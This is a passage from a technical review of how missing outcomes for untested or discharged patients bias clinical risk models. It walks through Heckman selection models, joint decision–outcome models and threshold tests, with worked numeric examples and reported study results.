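2. Train a second model on everyone to predict the chance of being tested, t̂, from the patient's record and group. This model then stays fixed.
3. Give every patient a working label, Q. For tested patients, Q is the actual result. For the others, it is the outcome model's current prediction, such as 0.2.
4. Retrain the outcome model to minimize L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(ỹ, ŷt̂), added up over all patients. L is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that differ from the labels.
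5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions stop changing.

The first term in step 4 keeps predictions close to the working labels. For untested patients, the second term becomes −Q × log(1 − ŷt̂), which pushes the prediction down, more strongly when t̂ is high. A high t̂ means clinicians nearly always test similar patients, so a positive case would probably have shown up as a positive result. If t̂ is zero, the term has no effect, so the method cannot learn about patients whom clinicians never test.

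The method assumes that the record is enough to predict the outcome, and that group membership affects testing but does not directly affect the outcome. Both assumptions are doubtful for emergency admission, because clinicians see things that are not in the record, and characteristics such as age and sex probably affect the risk of death as well as the decision to admit.

Chang and Wiens first evaluated the method on simulated patients, using 20,000 for training. In their main comparison, clinicians tested a quarter of the patients and were twice as likely to test the group with half the other group's disease rate. The method's median AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.657 when untested patients were labeled healthy. Training only on tested patients gave a higher median, 0.815, but a lower worst result across the simulations (0.623 against 0.768).

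The researchers also measured the area between the two groups' ROC curves (AUROC is the area under one such curve), which is zero if the model ranks both groups equally well. The new method had the smallest median area, 0.030, but this was only slightly smaller than the next best method's 0.034.

The second test used 5,301 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database. The task was to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within eight hours of a three-hour observation period. About 90% of the patients had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as correct and hid some of them using simulated testing rules. In the comparison they highlight, the method had a median AUROC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model trained on all the true labels. Three other methods had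 smaller gaps between Black and White patients, although one of them ranked patients worse than chance.

Neither test involved admission or death, and in both the simulated clinicians relied on recorded information. The method also distorts the predicted risks. For a tested patient who has the disease, both terms in step 4 raise the prediction, so each recorded case counts twice. This hardly affects ranking, which is what Chang and Wiens measured.

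If the 1,000 patients' appearance were recorded, a fully flexible model using this method would predict a risk of about 18% for those who look ill and 1% for the others, almost twice the true 10% and 0.5%. If their appearance were not recorded, the model would predict about 6.8% for everyone. The true average is 1.45%, so this is a larger error than training on admitted patients alone, which gives 3.7%.

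### Treating agreement among clinicians as a label

De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed in 2018 that when clinicians never admit a certain kind of patient, developers use that agreement to fill in the missing labels. They doubted that weighting alone could work, even without unobserved variables, because the cases that experts find easy may never get a label.

One solution begins with a model that predicts the human decision. If the decision that would reveal the outcome has a predicted probability below some limit, such as 5%, developers use the experts' judgment as the label. In an emergency department, they would label patients as survivors if clinicians almost always send similar patients home. Developers can then weight the remaining cases by the inverse of the predicted probability, so a 5% limit keeps every weight at or below 20.

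The researchers tried this on calls to the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. It made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few calls that staff were almost certain to dismiss. It did help in the altered version of the data, where the researchers assumed all dismissals were correct.

If a single doctor sees nearly all the patients of a certain kind, that doctor's habits could look like a consensus. To guard against this, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate how much each prediction of the human decision would change if one expert's cases counted slightly more. They accept a decision as a label only if the prediction does not depend heavily on one or a few experts.

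One study tested whether experts' decisions could supply missing labels, using vital signs from Boston emergency visits and 20 simulated triage experts. The goal was to predict which patients needed priority, but the observed label was hospitalization, which missed some priority patients who were older or in severe pain. A model trained on hospitalization had an AUROC of about 0.80 for predicting priority. Adding labels from the experts' consistent decisions raised it to about 0.86, even when the experts made many mistakes on other patients.

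Experts can agree and still be wrong. When all 20 simulated experts refused priority to every woman, the AUROC fell to 0.602, because the model learned their bias. The researchers acknowledge that one cannot tell from data on past decisions whether a consensus is correct. They suggest checking whether the new labels greatly change how often the model selects each group. In the simulation, the shared bias produced by far the largest change, but a large change could also mean that the labels had corrected an older bias.

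Labeling every discharged patient as a survivor is a problem for mortality models even if clinicians are nearly always right. In the Medicare study of early deaths, the label "survived the week" would have been correct for more than 99.8% of the visits that ended with the patient going home. But a model trained on those labels would learn nothing about which of these patients died, and they are the ones a triage model is supposed to find. The 2021 simulation used emergency data, but it predicted hospitalization rather than death, so hospitalization was not the decision that hid the outcome.

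### Withholding predictions

Chauhan and colleagues propose that a model make no prediction for patients unlike those it learned from. Their simplest version, T-Net, has two neural networks. The first learns from all patients to predict who would have a recorded outcome, and the second learns to predict risk from patients with recorded outcomes. If the first network classifies a new patient as similar to patients with recorded outcomes, the second predicts the patient's risk. Otherwise, the patient is left to the clinician's judgment. Another version, MT-Net, combines both tasks in one network, which helps when data are scarce.

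They compared these networks with weighting, imputation and other corrections on simulated patients, a US telephone survey about diabetes and Mexican records of COVID-19 tests, hiding between 5% and 40% of the outcomes in each dataset. Imputation did worst on all three, worse even than making no correction. On the simulated patients, the three correction methods they examined most closely ranked the selected patients almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on the others. Those simulations were especially difficult to correct because the chance of being selected depended partly on the outcome itself, which violates the missing-at-random assumption.

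T-Net's AUROC came within 0.005 of the ideal on the diabetes data and within 0.002 on the COVID-19 data. The ideal was the AUROC of the same risk network, measured only on patients who truly belonged to the selected group. T-Net's own AUROC was measured only on the patients it accepted, while the corrections had to produce a prediction for every patient. Its high score therefore shows that it could identify the selected patients, but doesn't show that it predicted risk better.

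The researchers did not test the approach on admission and mortality. There, it would often withhold predictions for patients whom clinicians would otherwise send home, and those are the predictions a department needs most. Withholding predictions also doesn't solve the problem of unobservables. The 1,000 patients with identical records each have a 27% chance of admission. If the threshold for making a prediction is a 50% chance of admission, the network makes none for these patients. If the threshold is 20%, it gives them all the same wrong risk of 3.7%.

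## Modelling the decision and the outcome together

Weighting and imputation use the admission decision mainly to determine which outcomes are missing, but the decision is also evidence about the patient. If a clinician examined a woman and sent her home, the clinician probably saw nothing alarming, so her risk is probably lower than that of other patients with the same record. A joint model, which is fitted to the decisions and the outcomes together, can use this evidence.

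Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. Schubert and colleagues apply it to patients whom doctors did not test, and the version for patients sent home is

odds of death among those sent home = true odds × P(D = discharge | X, Y = 1) / P(D = discharge | X, Y = 0).

In the example of 1,000 patients with identical records, clinicians sent home 32% of those who would die and 74% of those who would live. The ratio of these percentages is 0.43, which lowers the risk from 1.45% to 0.63%. Nobody can calculate this ratio without knowing which of the discharged patients died, so a joint model has to make up for the missing information with assumptions about how clinicians decide.

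### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman developed the standard model in the 1970s to study wages. His working paper *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977), published in *Econometrica* in 1979, points out that researchers see market wages only for women who work, and that women decide whether to work partly based on what they could earn. Having children also affects that decision, so among working women it can appear to affect wages even if it has no effect on what employers offer.

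The model has one equation for the decision and one for the outcome. For hospital admission they would be

admit if Xγ + u > 0,

Y = Xβ + Z.

Here Xγ and Xβ are weighted sums of the recorded data, with different weights. The error u stands for everything else that influenced the clinician, and Z for everything else that affected the outcome. Heckman assumes that u and Z follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation ρ.

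The correlation ρ represents what the clinician knew and the record lacks. If ρ is zero, the clinician's unrecorded reasons were unrelated to the patient's risk, and outcomes are missing at random. If ρ is positive and higher Y means a worse outcome, patients whom clinicians admitted despite a reassuring record tend to be sicker than the record suggests, and those they sent home tend to be healthier than it suggests.

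Among admitted patients with record X, the average outcome is

Xβ + ρσλ, with λ = φ(Xγ) / Φ(Xγ),

where σ is the standard deviation of Z, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. λ is the average of u among the admitted patients, or roughly how much unrecorded concern it took to get a patient like this admitted. It is about 2.1 for patients with a 5% chance of admission, 1.2 at 27% and 0.2 at 90%. An ordinary regression on admitted patients leaves λ out, so it attributes some of λ's effect to the variables in X.

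Heckman's two-step method adds the missing λ to the outcome regression. Researchers first use all the patients to estimate the chance of admission, then calculate λ for each admitted patient and include it as another variable. Fitting both equations at once is statistically more efficient, but it was expensive on the slow computers of the 1970s. Toomet and Henningsen report in *Sample Selection Models in R* that the two-step method cost $15 in 1976 and the joint fit cost $700.

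For yes-or-no outcomes such as death, *Heckman imputation models for binary or continuous MNAR outcomes and MAR predictors* uses a hidden score for the outcome as well, so that Y = 1 if Xβ + Z > 0. Researchers observe only whether the score is above zero.

### Where the correlation comes from

The example of 1,000 patients with identical records shows how little we can learn about ρ from the data. The hospital has two figures: clinicians admitted 27% of the patients, and 3.7% of those admitted died. The model has three unknowns: the overall chance of admission, the overall risk of death and ρ. Each row of the following table fits both figures perfectly.

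| Correlation ρ | Overall mortality | Mortality among those sent home |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 74% | 100% |
| 0 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.41 | 1.45% | 0.63% |
| 1 | 0.99% | 0% |

The extremes match the assumption-free worst-case bounds. With identical records, Heckman's model therefore adds nothing until someone supplies a value for ρ.

The best way to estimate the correlation ρ is with a variable that affects admission but not risk. Economists call the assumption that such a variable exists an exclusion restriction, because they exclude the variable from the outcome equation. Suppose that on days with more free beds, clinicians admit 50% of the same kind of patient instead of 27%. If ρ were zero, mortality among the admitted would stay at 3.7%. If ρ were 0.41, it would fall to 2.5%, because the additional patients would be less sick, and if ρ were 1, it would fall to 2.0%.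 Researchers can therefore estimate ρ from the size of the fall, provided that the free beds do not also affect how well patients do.

Without an excluded variable, ρ can be estimated only from the assumed shape of the model. Suppose the record contains only whether blood pressure is normal or low. The hospital knows four numbers, an admission rate and a mortality rate for each group, but the model has five unknowns: two weights in each equation, plus ρ. If the record distinguishes three levels of blood pressure, there are six numbers and still five unknowns, so ρ can be calculated. But this works only because the model assumes that each step down in blood pressure adds the same amount to the score. If the real effect is curved, the estimate of ρ may reflect that curve instead of selection.

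Published results follow the same pattern. *Estimation in a Generalization of Bivariate Probit Models with Dummy Endogenous Regressors* (2018) reports that in a related model, where the decision can also affect the outcome, the data cannot determine the parameters if both equations contain only the same yes-or-no variable. Continuous variables can let the data determine the parameters of Heckman's original model, but only through the curvature that the normal distribution implies. Researchers who don't assume a particular distribution need another way to determine the parameters. *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) credits the econometrician Gary Chamberlain with proposing the exclusion restriction for this purpose in 1986.

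Toomet and Henningsen simulated 500 cases with a true correlation of −0.7 and fitted Heckman's model to them.

| Simulation | Estimated correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| With an excluded variable | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| Without one | −0.13 | 0.73 |
| Without one, but with a predictor that varies ten times as much | −0.77 | 0.09 |

The second estimate is useless because it is compatible with almost any correlation. The third is good because the predictor varied so widely that some cases were nearly certain to be selected. Selection causes no bias among those cases, so the outcome equation can be estimated from them directly. Emergency departments also have such cases, since clinicians admit nearly everyone in shock. But using those patients to learn about patients with sprained ankles assumes that the same equation holds across the whole range of patients.

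All three simulations used normal errors, as the model assumes. When Toomet and Henningsen used strongly skewed errors in a related model with two possible outcomes, the fitting procedure often failed to converge. In one case where it did converge, it estimated an intercept of −0.55 with a standard error of 0.06, although the true value was zero. A hospital with real data would see the small standard error and could not tell that the estimate was wrong.

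Several recent papers propose ways to weaken these assumptions. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) does not assume a normal distribution or a linear selection equation, but it needs at least one continuous variable. *Poisson Regression under Multivariate Sample Selection* (2026) handles counts, such as the number of hospital visits, without an excluded variable, but still assumes a normal distribution. These results show what unlimited data could determine if the assumptions hold, but they don't guarantee a precise estimate from a real hospital's data.

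Khan, Tamer and Yao (2024), in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, address the setting closest to hospital mortality, with a yes-or-no decision, a yes-or-no outcome and many variables. They make no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. One version of their method first estimates each case's selection score, then compares selected cases with similar selection scores and similar outcome scores. Selection affects these cases about equally, so it largely cancels out of the comparison.

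The method requires every combination of a selection score and an outcome score to occur among the selected cases. This requirement would be hard to meet in an emergency department, where few patients have records that suggest both a high risk of death and a low chance of admission. It also estimates the weights on the variables, not the level of risk, so by itself the method could rank patients but not give them calibrated probabilities. Khan and colleagues tried it on simulations and records of police stops, not on patients.

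### A model of decisions based on risk

Heckman's two equations treat the decision and the outcome as separate processes whose errors happen to be correlated. But clinicians admit patients largely because they think those patients are at risk. Balachandar and colleagues, in a paper for the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference, build this into the model. They wrote it for medical tests, but it has the same form for admission:

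1. Z is drawn from a distribution with spread σ.
2. r = Xβ + Z.
3. Y = 1 with a probability that rises with r.
4. D = admission with a probability that rises with αr + XΔ.

In the first line, Z combines all of a patient's unobservables into one number. The second line adds Z to the recorded data to produce a risk score, r. In the third, r determines the chance of death.

The fourth line describes the clinician's admission decision, which depends on the same risk score. α measures how strongly the chance of admission depends on risk. The weights Δ capture how information in the record affects admission for reasons other than risk. If clinicians are more likely to admit people who live alone than others at the same risk, living alone has a positive weight in Δ.

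Heckman's model is a special case. Let Z be normal, let the outcome be the risk score itself, and let the chance of admission be Φ(αr + XΔ). A clinician with that chance of admitting a patient behaves like one who adds a standard normal error, ε, and admits if the total is above zero. Replacing r with Xβ + Z gives

admit if X(αβ + Δ) + αZ + ε > 0.

This is Heckman's first equation, apart from a change of scale, and its error is αZ + ε. The outcome's error is Z. The two are correlated because both contain Z, and the correlation is

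ρ = ασ / √(α²σ² + 1).

In the formula, ρ is large if the record misses a lot (high σ) and clinicians respond strongly to what it misses (high α). Because ρ depends only on the product ασ, a weak response to large hidden differences looks the same as a strong response to small ones. With a continuous outcome, such as a blood test result, researchers can estimate σ from how much the results vary among patients with similar records. A yes-or-no outcome such as death has no such spread, so Balachandar and colleagues have to fix either α or σ in advance.

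They also assume that α is positive, which rules out negative correlations. For the 1,000 patients with identical records, this leaves the same range of overall mortality as the earlier assumption that clinicians have some skill.

### Two constraints

Balachandar and colleagues narrow the possibilities further with facts from outside the data. The first, which they call the prevalence constraint, is that researchers know the average outcome in the whole population. If overall mortality among the 1,000 patients is known to be 1.45%, mortality among those sent home must satisfy

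1.45% = 0.27 × 3.67% + 0.73 × q,

which makes q 0.63%. In the table of correlations, this picks out the row with ρ at 0.41.

This works so well because every patient has the same record. When records differ, the constraint fixes only the average risk of the patients sent home. It doesn't determine how their deaths are divided between, for example, people with chest pain and people with fatigue, so that division still depends on the rest of the model.

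Under the expertise constraint, some recorded variables affect the decision only through risk, so their weights in Δ are zero. For example, a woman's height is slightly related to her risk of breast cancer, but a doctor has no other reason to consider it when ordering a mammogram. The weight of such a variable in the decision is α times its weight in the outcome. This is useful because researchers see the decision for every patient. If clinicians admit patients more often as their breathing rate rises, and only because of the risk, researchers can learn from admission rates how risk rises with breathing rate, even where few outcomes are available.

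An exclusion restriction requires a variable that affects the decision but is unrelated to risk, whereas the expertise constraint requires one that affects the decision only because of risk. The expertise constraint treats clinicians' judgment about that variable as correct, so if they underestimate the danger of fatigue, as the Medicare study of early deaths suggests they might, a model with an expertise constraint on fatigue will tend to underestimate it too.

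Balachandar and colleagues prove that fixing one unknown never makes the estimates of the others less precise on average. The proof uses the law of total variance:

Var(θ) = E[Var(θ | c)] + Var(E[θ | c]),

where θ is an unknown and c is the one that the constraint fixes. The last term can't be negative, so the average variance that remains once c is known can't be larger than the original variance. But precision isn't accuracy. If the constraint is false, the model may become more confident in a wrong answer.

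In simulations with 200 datasets, both constraints also generally moved the estimates closer to the true values, except that the expertise constraint did not help with σ². These conditions were favorable because the simulated patients and doctors followed the model exactly and the constraints were true.

### Breast cancer in the UK Biobank

The main test on real people used the 54,746 women aged 45 or under whose data showed the misleading age pattern described earlier. They were volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large research database. Over ten years, 51% of them had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in about 3% of those tested.

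Balachandar and colleagues used data on genetic risk, any previous biopsy, age at first period, height, neighborhood deprivation, race and age. They set the prevalence at 2%, based on national cancer statistics, and fixed α at 1. They applied the expertise constraint to biopsy, age at first period and height. They left race and deprivation out of the constraint because access to care is unequal, genetic risk because doctors may not know it, and age because screening policy depends on it.

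The prevalence constraint makes it possible to estimate the cancer rate among untested women. If 2% of all the women had cancer, and 3% of the tested half did, then about 1% of the untested women must have had it, though only 0.05% of them have a recorded diagnosis.

The researchers then sorted the women into fifths by predicted risk. Among tested women whose data they had not used to fit the model, 6.0% of the highest fifth had cancer, compared with 1.8% of the lowest. Among untested women who returned for a later Biobank visit, 4.1% of the highest fifth reported a new cancer diagnosis, compared with 1.6% of the lowest. The AUROC was 0.63 in both groups, which is modest but similar to that of established breast cancer models.

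The later visits provide a test of predictions for people without labels, which few of the methods so far have had. The test is imperfect because it covers only women who returned, and volunteers who return may be healthier or more attentive to their health. It also counts cancers that doctors found after the ten-year period, while the model predicted cancers within it.

The comparison with simpler methods is less flattering. Here is the joint model next to a model that counts every untested woman as healthy:

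| | Joint model | Untested women counted as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, tested | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| AUROC, untested who returned | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Cancer rate in highest fifth ÷ lowest fifth, tested | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Same ratio, untested who returned | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The joint model ranks women somewhat better overall, but the crude method does equally well on the last measure. None of these measures tests calibration, where counting untested women as healthy should do the most harm.

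The prevalence constraint helped more clearly with age. Without it, the joint model reproduced the false age trend seen among tested women, as did weighting by the chance of a mammogram. With it, the estimated risk kept rising with age, because the constraint prevents the model from assigning high risk to the many young women whom doctors never tested.

There is also some evidence that Z captures real differences between the women. The researchers had left family history of breast cancer out of the model, although it affects both testing and risk. Of the women with the highest estimated Z, 15.6% had a family history, compared with 7.5% of those with the lowest.

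The estimated weights changed little when the researchers assumed 50% more or 50% fewer cancers among the untested women, or used a normal distribution for Z instead of a uniform one. One estimate did depend on whether α was 1 or 2, namely how many fewer mammograms women with high genetic risk had than their risk would justify. Because the data can't determine α here, they also can't determine exactly how much doctors underused genetic information.

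### What an emergency department could supply

Sadhuka and colleagues have since extended joint modelling to emergency care. Any department that wants to use such a model has to decide which constraints it can justify.

A prevalence constraint looks the most practical. With a label that exists for everyone, such as death within 30 days, the hospital would need only the number of deaths among discharged patients. A death registry could provide that number without identifying the patients who died, which might be easier to approve than releasing individual records. If the hospital can get the individual records, it should use those instead.

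The total has to be very accurate, however. If someone estimates overall mortality among the 1,000 patients at 1.6% instead of 1.45%, the implied mortality among those sent home rises from 0.63% to 0.84%. An error of about a tenth in the total thus inflates the inferred rate by a third. In Boston the problem would be worse. Wards and intensive care had roughly 4,600 deaths between them, while at the Medicare rates only 130 to 270 patients would have died within a week of going home. A 5% error in the total would be about as large as the number of deaths the model was supposed to estimate. Obtaining the death rate among discharged patients directly would be much better. A national rate would work only if it came from similar patients, since the rate at academic hospitals in the Medicare study was half the overall one.

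Expertise constraints are harder to defend. Clinicians may admit older people because nobody at home can look after them, so age and living situation affect admission for reasons other than the risk of death. The patient's main complaint is a doubtful candidate for the constraint because of cases like fatigue. Vital signs are the best candidates, but clinicians admit nearly everyone whose vital signs are very abnormal, so outcomes for those patients are already plentiful. The constraint would be most valuable for mildly abnormal values, where clinicians' judgment is also least certain.

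Exclusion restrictions have a similar weakness. The number of free beds affects admission, but it may also affect mortality directly, since care can be worse in a full hospital. The physician who happens to be on duty is a more promising variable.

Admission, unlike a mammogram, can prevent the outcome, and no constraint on the joint model fixes this problem. For the asthmatic patients with pneumonia, a joint model with a single risk score would estimate a low risk from the few deaths and account for the many admissions with a large weight on asthma in Δ, as though doctors were being overcautious. An expertise constraint would rule out that large weight, so the estimated risk would have to fall somewhere between the high risk implied by the admissions and the low risk implied by the deaths. Handling this properly requires separate risks for the two decisions, Y(admit) and Y(discharge), which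 adds more unknowns to estimate from the same data.

A department that can't defend any constraint can report a range of risks instead of a single number. *Hidden Tails* (2026) does this for the average loss among the worst-affected cases, and calculates which additional outcomes would narrow the range most for a given cost. An emergency department could collect additional outcomes by telephoning a sample of patients after they go home. Calling patients at random would be inefficient, because at the Medicare rate of 0.12% a thousand calls would find about one death within a week. The department would have to concentrate on groups in which deaths are more likely and clinicians' judgment is in doubt, such as older patients sent home with unexplained fatigue or confusion.

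## A joint model of admission to the ward and to intensive care

Emergency clinicians who don't send a patient home must choose between an ordinary ward and intensive care. Sadhuka and colleagues model both decisions on a single scale of risk. Patients above a low threshold go to a ward, and those above a higher one go to intensive care. They fitted the model to the Boston emergency visits, which brings joint modelling closer to the problem of deaths after discharge than the breast cancer study did. They also used the model to examine whether clinicians admit women and men at the same level of risk, a method researchers first developed in studies of police searches.

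### Threshold tests

Suppose police officers search Black drivers more often than white drivers. That alone can't show bias, because the two groups might differ in how often they carry contraband. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the success rates of the searches instead, which researchers call an outcome test. If officers search one group on weaker evidence, a smaller share of those searches should find contraband.

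Outcome tests can also mislead. Pierson (2020), in *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests*, gives an invented medical example. Half of the patients in each racial group have no symptoms and a 5% chance of having COVID-19. Among patients with symptoms, the chance is 50% for white patients and 75% for Black patients. Doctors test everyone whose chance is above 10%. The tests are positive for 50% of the white patients and 75% of the Black patients, so it looks as though doctors require stronger evidence before testing Black patients, even though the threshold is the same for both groups.

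This is the problem of infra-marginality. A double standard affects people close to the threshold, but a success rate is an average over everyone beyond it, many of whom may be far beyond it.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed the threshold test to get around this. They assume that each driver has some probability p of carrying contraband, given everything the officer can see. The officer searches if p is above a threshold, which may depend on the driver's race and the police department, and the search finds contraband with probability p. They estimate the thresholds together with the distribution of p in each group. They don't need a record of what the officer saw, because the distribution of p stands in for it. This makes the test attractive for emergency care, where the main difficulty is that clinicians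 see things the data don't record.

They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by 100 police departments in North Carolina. In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. An outcome test would indicate bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated search thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggest bias against Black drivers.

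The test's weakness is that it has to estimate more quantities than the data can determine. For each racial group in each department, the data contain two numbers, a search rate and a success rate, but there are three unknowns: the threshold, the average risk and the spread of risk. Simoiu and colleagues made up for the missing information by assuming that race and department each shift the risk distribution separately, and by using prior distributions, which describe how plausible each value is before the data are seen. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) point out in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that the test's results therefore depend partly on the priors and the form of the model.

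### One kind of patient, step by step

In the hospital version, a patient's recorded data X determine a mean risk of death, m, through the same formula as in logistic regression. Patients with the same record vary around m because clinicians know things about them that aren't recorded. The shape of that variation comes from *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017). Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel chose it because computers can handle it quickly, and it cut the time to fit one police model from nearly two hours to under a minute.

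Imagine that everything the clinician notices beyond the record adds up to a single signal, x. Among patients who will live, x follows a standard normal curve centered on 0. Among those who will die, the curve has the same shape but is centered on δ. The clinician sees x and works out the patient's risk by Bayes' rule:

p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − m) / m) × exp(−δx + δ²/2)).

δ measures how much the clinician's extra information is worth. At δ = 0 the clinician knows nothing useful beyond the record, and everyone with that record has risk m. At δ = 1, if one of two patients with the same record will die and the other will live, the clinician has a 76% chance of rating the first as the higher risk. (The general formula is Φ(δ/√2), with Φ as in Heckman's model.)

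In this example, a record has a mean risk of 1%, δ is 1, and clinicians admit patients whose risk is above 2%. There is only one threshold for now.

1. **Find the signal at which risk reaches 2%.** The odds at 2% are 2.02 times the odds at 1%, so x = (ln 2.02 + 0.5) / 1 = 1.20.
2. **Find who is above it.** The signal exceeds 1.20 for 11.4% of the patients who will live and 41.9% of those who will die.
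3. **Count them.** For 10,000 patients with this record:

| | Will die | Will live | Total | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 42 | 1,133 | 1,175 | 3.6% |
| Sent home | 58 | 8,767 | 8,825 | 0.66% |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1.0% |

Clinicians admit about 11.7% of these patients, and a model trained only on those admitted would predict a 3.6% risk for everyone with this record.

### Four paths through the hospital

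The full model has a ward threshold, t_ward, and a higher threshold for intensive care, t_ICU. Let p₁ be the patient's risk as the emergency clinician sees it, and p₂ the risk as the ward clinician sees it later. A visit can take four paths:

| Path | Probability of the decisions | Mortality on this path |
|---|---|---|
| Sent home | P(p₁ < t_ward) | Not observed |
| Ward only | P(t_ward ≤ p₁ < t_ICU) × P(p₂ < t_ICU) | Average p₂ below t_ICU |
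| Ward, then intensive care | P(t_ward ≤ p₁ < t_ICU) × P(p₂ ≥ t_ICU) | Average p₂ above t_ICU |
| Directly to intensive care | P(p₁ ≥ t_ICU) | Average p₁ above t_ICU |

The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability of the observed data if those parameters were correct. Each visit contributes the probability of the decisions made about the patient. For an admitted patient, the researchers multiply this probability by the mortality in the last column if the patient died, or by one minus that mortality if the patient lived. A patient who went home contributes only the probability of that decision, but still affects the estimates. The researchers then combine the likelihood with priors to get a range of plausible values for each parameter.

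Once a patient is on the ward, the model recalculates the mean risk using any new data, which could in principle include X-rays. The Boston version adds only age to the triage data. If a ward patient's blood pressure collapsed on the second night, that change would enter the model only through the patient's move to intensive care.

The formulas also make a simplification that matters for selective labels, which is that the ward risk p₂ is independent of p₁ once the record is known. If a patient with good vital signs was admitted because she looked ill, how she looked has no effect on her ward risk in the model.

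Suppose that, for the earlier record with a mean risk of 1%, nobody goes straight to intensive care and the ward adds no data. Clinicians admit 11.7% of patients, and 3.6% of those admitted die. With a fresh draw, the expected mortality of patients who pass through the ward is m, so the model would have to set m to 3.6% to match the deaths. Training on admitted patients alone gives the same wrong answer. With δ still at 1, the model would then put the ward threshold at 7.2% instead of 2%. The error should be smaller in Boston, because some patients go directly to intensive care and the formulas allow for selection among them, but it isn't clear by how much.

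### How the data determine δ

Even without that simplification, one kind of record can't reveal how much clinicians know. The hospital sees that they admitted 11.7% of the patients and that 3.6% of those died. Each row of this table fits both figures:

| δ | Mean risk | Threshold | Mortality among those sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73% | 2.75% | 1.49% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 2.00% | 0.66% |
| 2 | 0.53% | 0.80% | 0.13% |

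Mortality among those sent home differs more than tenfold between the top and bottom rows, and the threshold more than threefold.

As with Heckman's model, variety in the records makes it possible to choose between such rows. If the record shows whether blood pressure is normal or low, the hospital's four numbers match four unknowns: two mean risks, δ and the threshold. The threshold model has one unknown fewer than Heckman's because it assumes that the record affects admission only through the risk of death. This is the expertise constraint from the breast cancer study, applied to every recorded variable instead of a chosen few. The threshold model also assumes that δ is the same for everyone at a given stage, which means that clinicians learn as much from looking at a patient with a cough as from looking at a patient with a headache.

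These are strong assumptions. Clinicians may keep a patient with chest pain overnight to repeat a test, even though they think death is very unlikely. Under the model, that caution counts as evidence of risk.

The prior for δ may also influence the result. It is half of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts 95% of the weight on values below 1. This amounts to assuming that clinicians probably see fairly little of importance beyond the record. Data from 425,087 visits can easily outweigh a prior, but only if the assumptions above allow δ to be determined from the data.

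### Simulated patients

Sadhuka and colleagues first tested the model on simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. Each patient had six features, three of them visible only after the first decision. They hid the outcome of every patient who did not reach the last stage, and compared the joint model with simpler ones over 1,000 simulations.

| | Joint model | Best simpler model |
|---|---|---|
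| Average error in the intercept | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Average error per coefficient | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.786 | 0.743 |
| ECE | 0.040 | 0.155 |

Among the simpler models, a logistic regression that predicted admission to intensive care instead of death had the best AUROC and ECE. It did well because the simulated clinicians based their decisions only on risk, so those decisions were a noisy label for risk that existed for every patient.

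The simulation's conditions favored the joint model. Simulated clinicians knew each patient's exact risk and always followed the thresholds. The simulation drew each patient's risk anew at the second stage, as in the formulas, and drew the intercept, the coefficients and δ from the model's own priors. The average simulated risk of death was about 50%, compared with roughly 1% in the Boston data, so each simulated patient provided far more information about mortality.

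The results show that the fitting procedure works when the model is true. The reported intervals for the comparisons by sex and race therefore probably describe random error well, but they don't allow for the possibility that real clinicians behave differently from simulated ones.

### Predictions for Boston patients

The scores on the Boston records are again averages over two tasks, predicting death among hospitalized patients and predicting admission to intensive care.

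| | AUROC, women | AUROC, men | ECE, women | ECE, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Logistic regression on intensive care | 0.674 | 0.669 | 0.276 | 0.331 |
| Logistic regression on observed deaths | 0.658 | 0.643 | 0.145 | 0.108 |

The joint model ranks patients only slightly better than the simpler models, by 0.003 for women and 0.009 for men. Its advantage in calibration appears much larger but is hard to interpret, because the simpler models' calibration errors are implausibly large for such uncommon outcomes. A model that predicted the average rate for every patient would have an ECE close to zero. The model that counted discharged patients as survivors also had an implausibly large error.

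Sadhuka and colleagues report that models trained only on deaths tended to rank patients by risk of death better than the joint model did. This result matters more for mortality prediction, but the average hides it too, because the joint model was better at predicting intensive care. The joint model's "risk" therefore partly measures how clinicians behave. If women appear to need a higher risk to get into intensive care, some of the difference could arise because fitting the score to clinicians' decisions pulled it away from the best prediction of death.

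None of these scores covers patients who went home, although the state death records linked to MIMIC-IV could provide a test. For now, only the simulations support the claim that joint modelling improves predictions for discharged patients.

### Thresholds for women and men

The researchers fitted the model separately to 229,898 visits by women and 195,189 by men. The thresholds are estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two rows are simple counts.

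| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Ward threshold | 0.43% (0.39–0.47) | 0.32% (0.28–0.36) |
| Intensive care threshold | 5.1% (4.8–5.3) | 4.5% (4.3–4.7) |
| Admitted to hospital | 46% | 52% |
| Reached intensive care | 5.7% | 8.0% |

If the intensive care thresholds are read literally, a man with a 4.8% risk of death goes to intensive care and a woman with the same risk goes to a ward. Sadhuka and colleagues give the same thresholds in the version published in the proceedings of the 2025 Machine Learning for Health Symposium.

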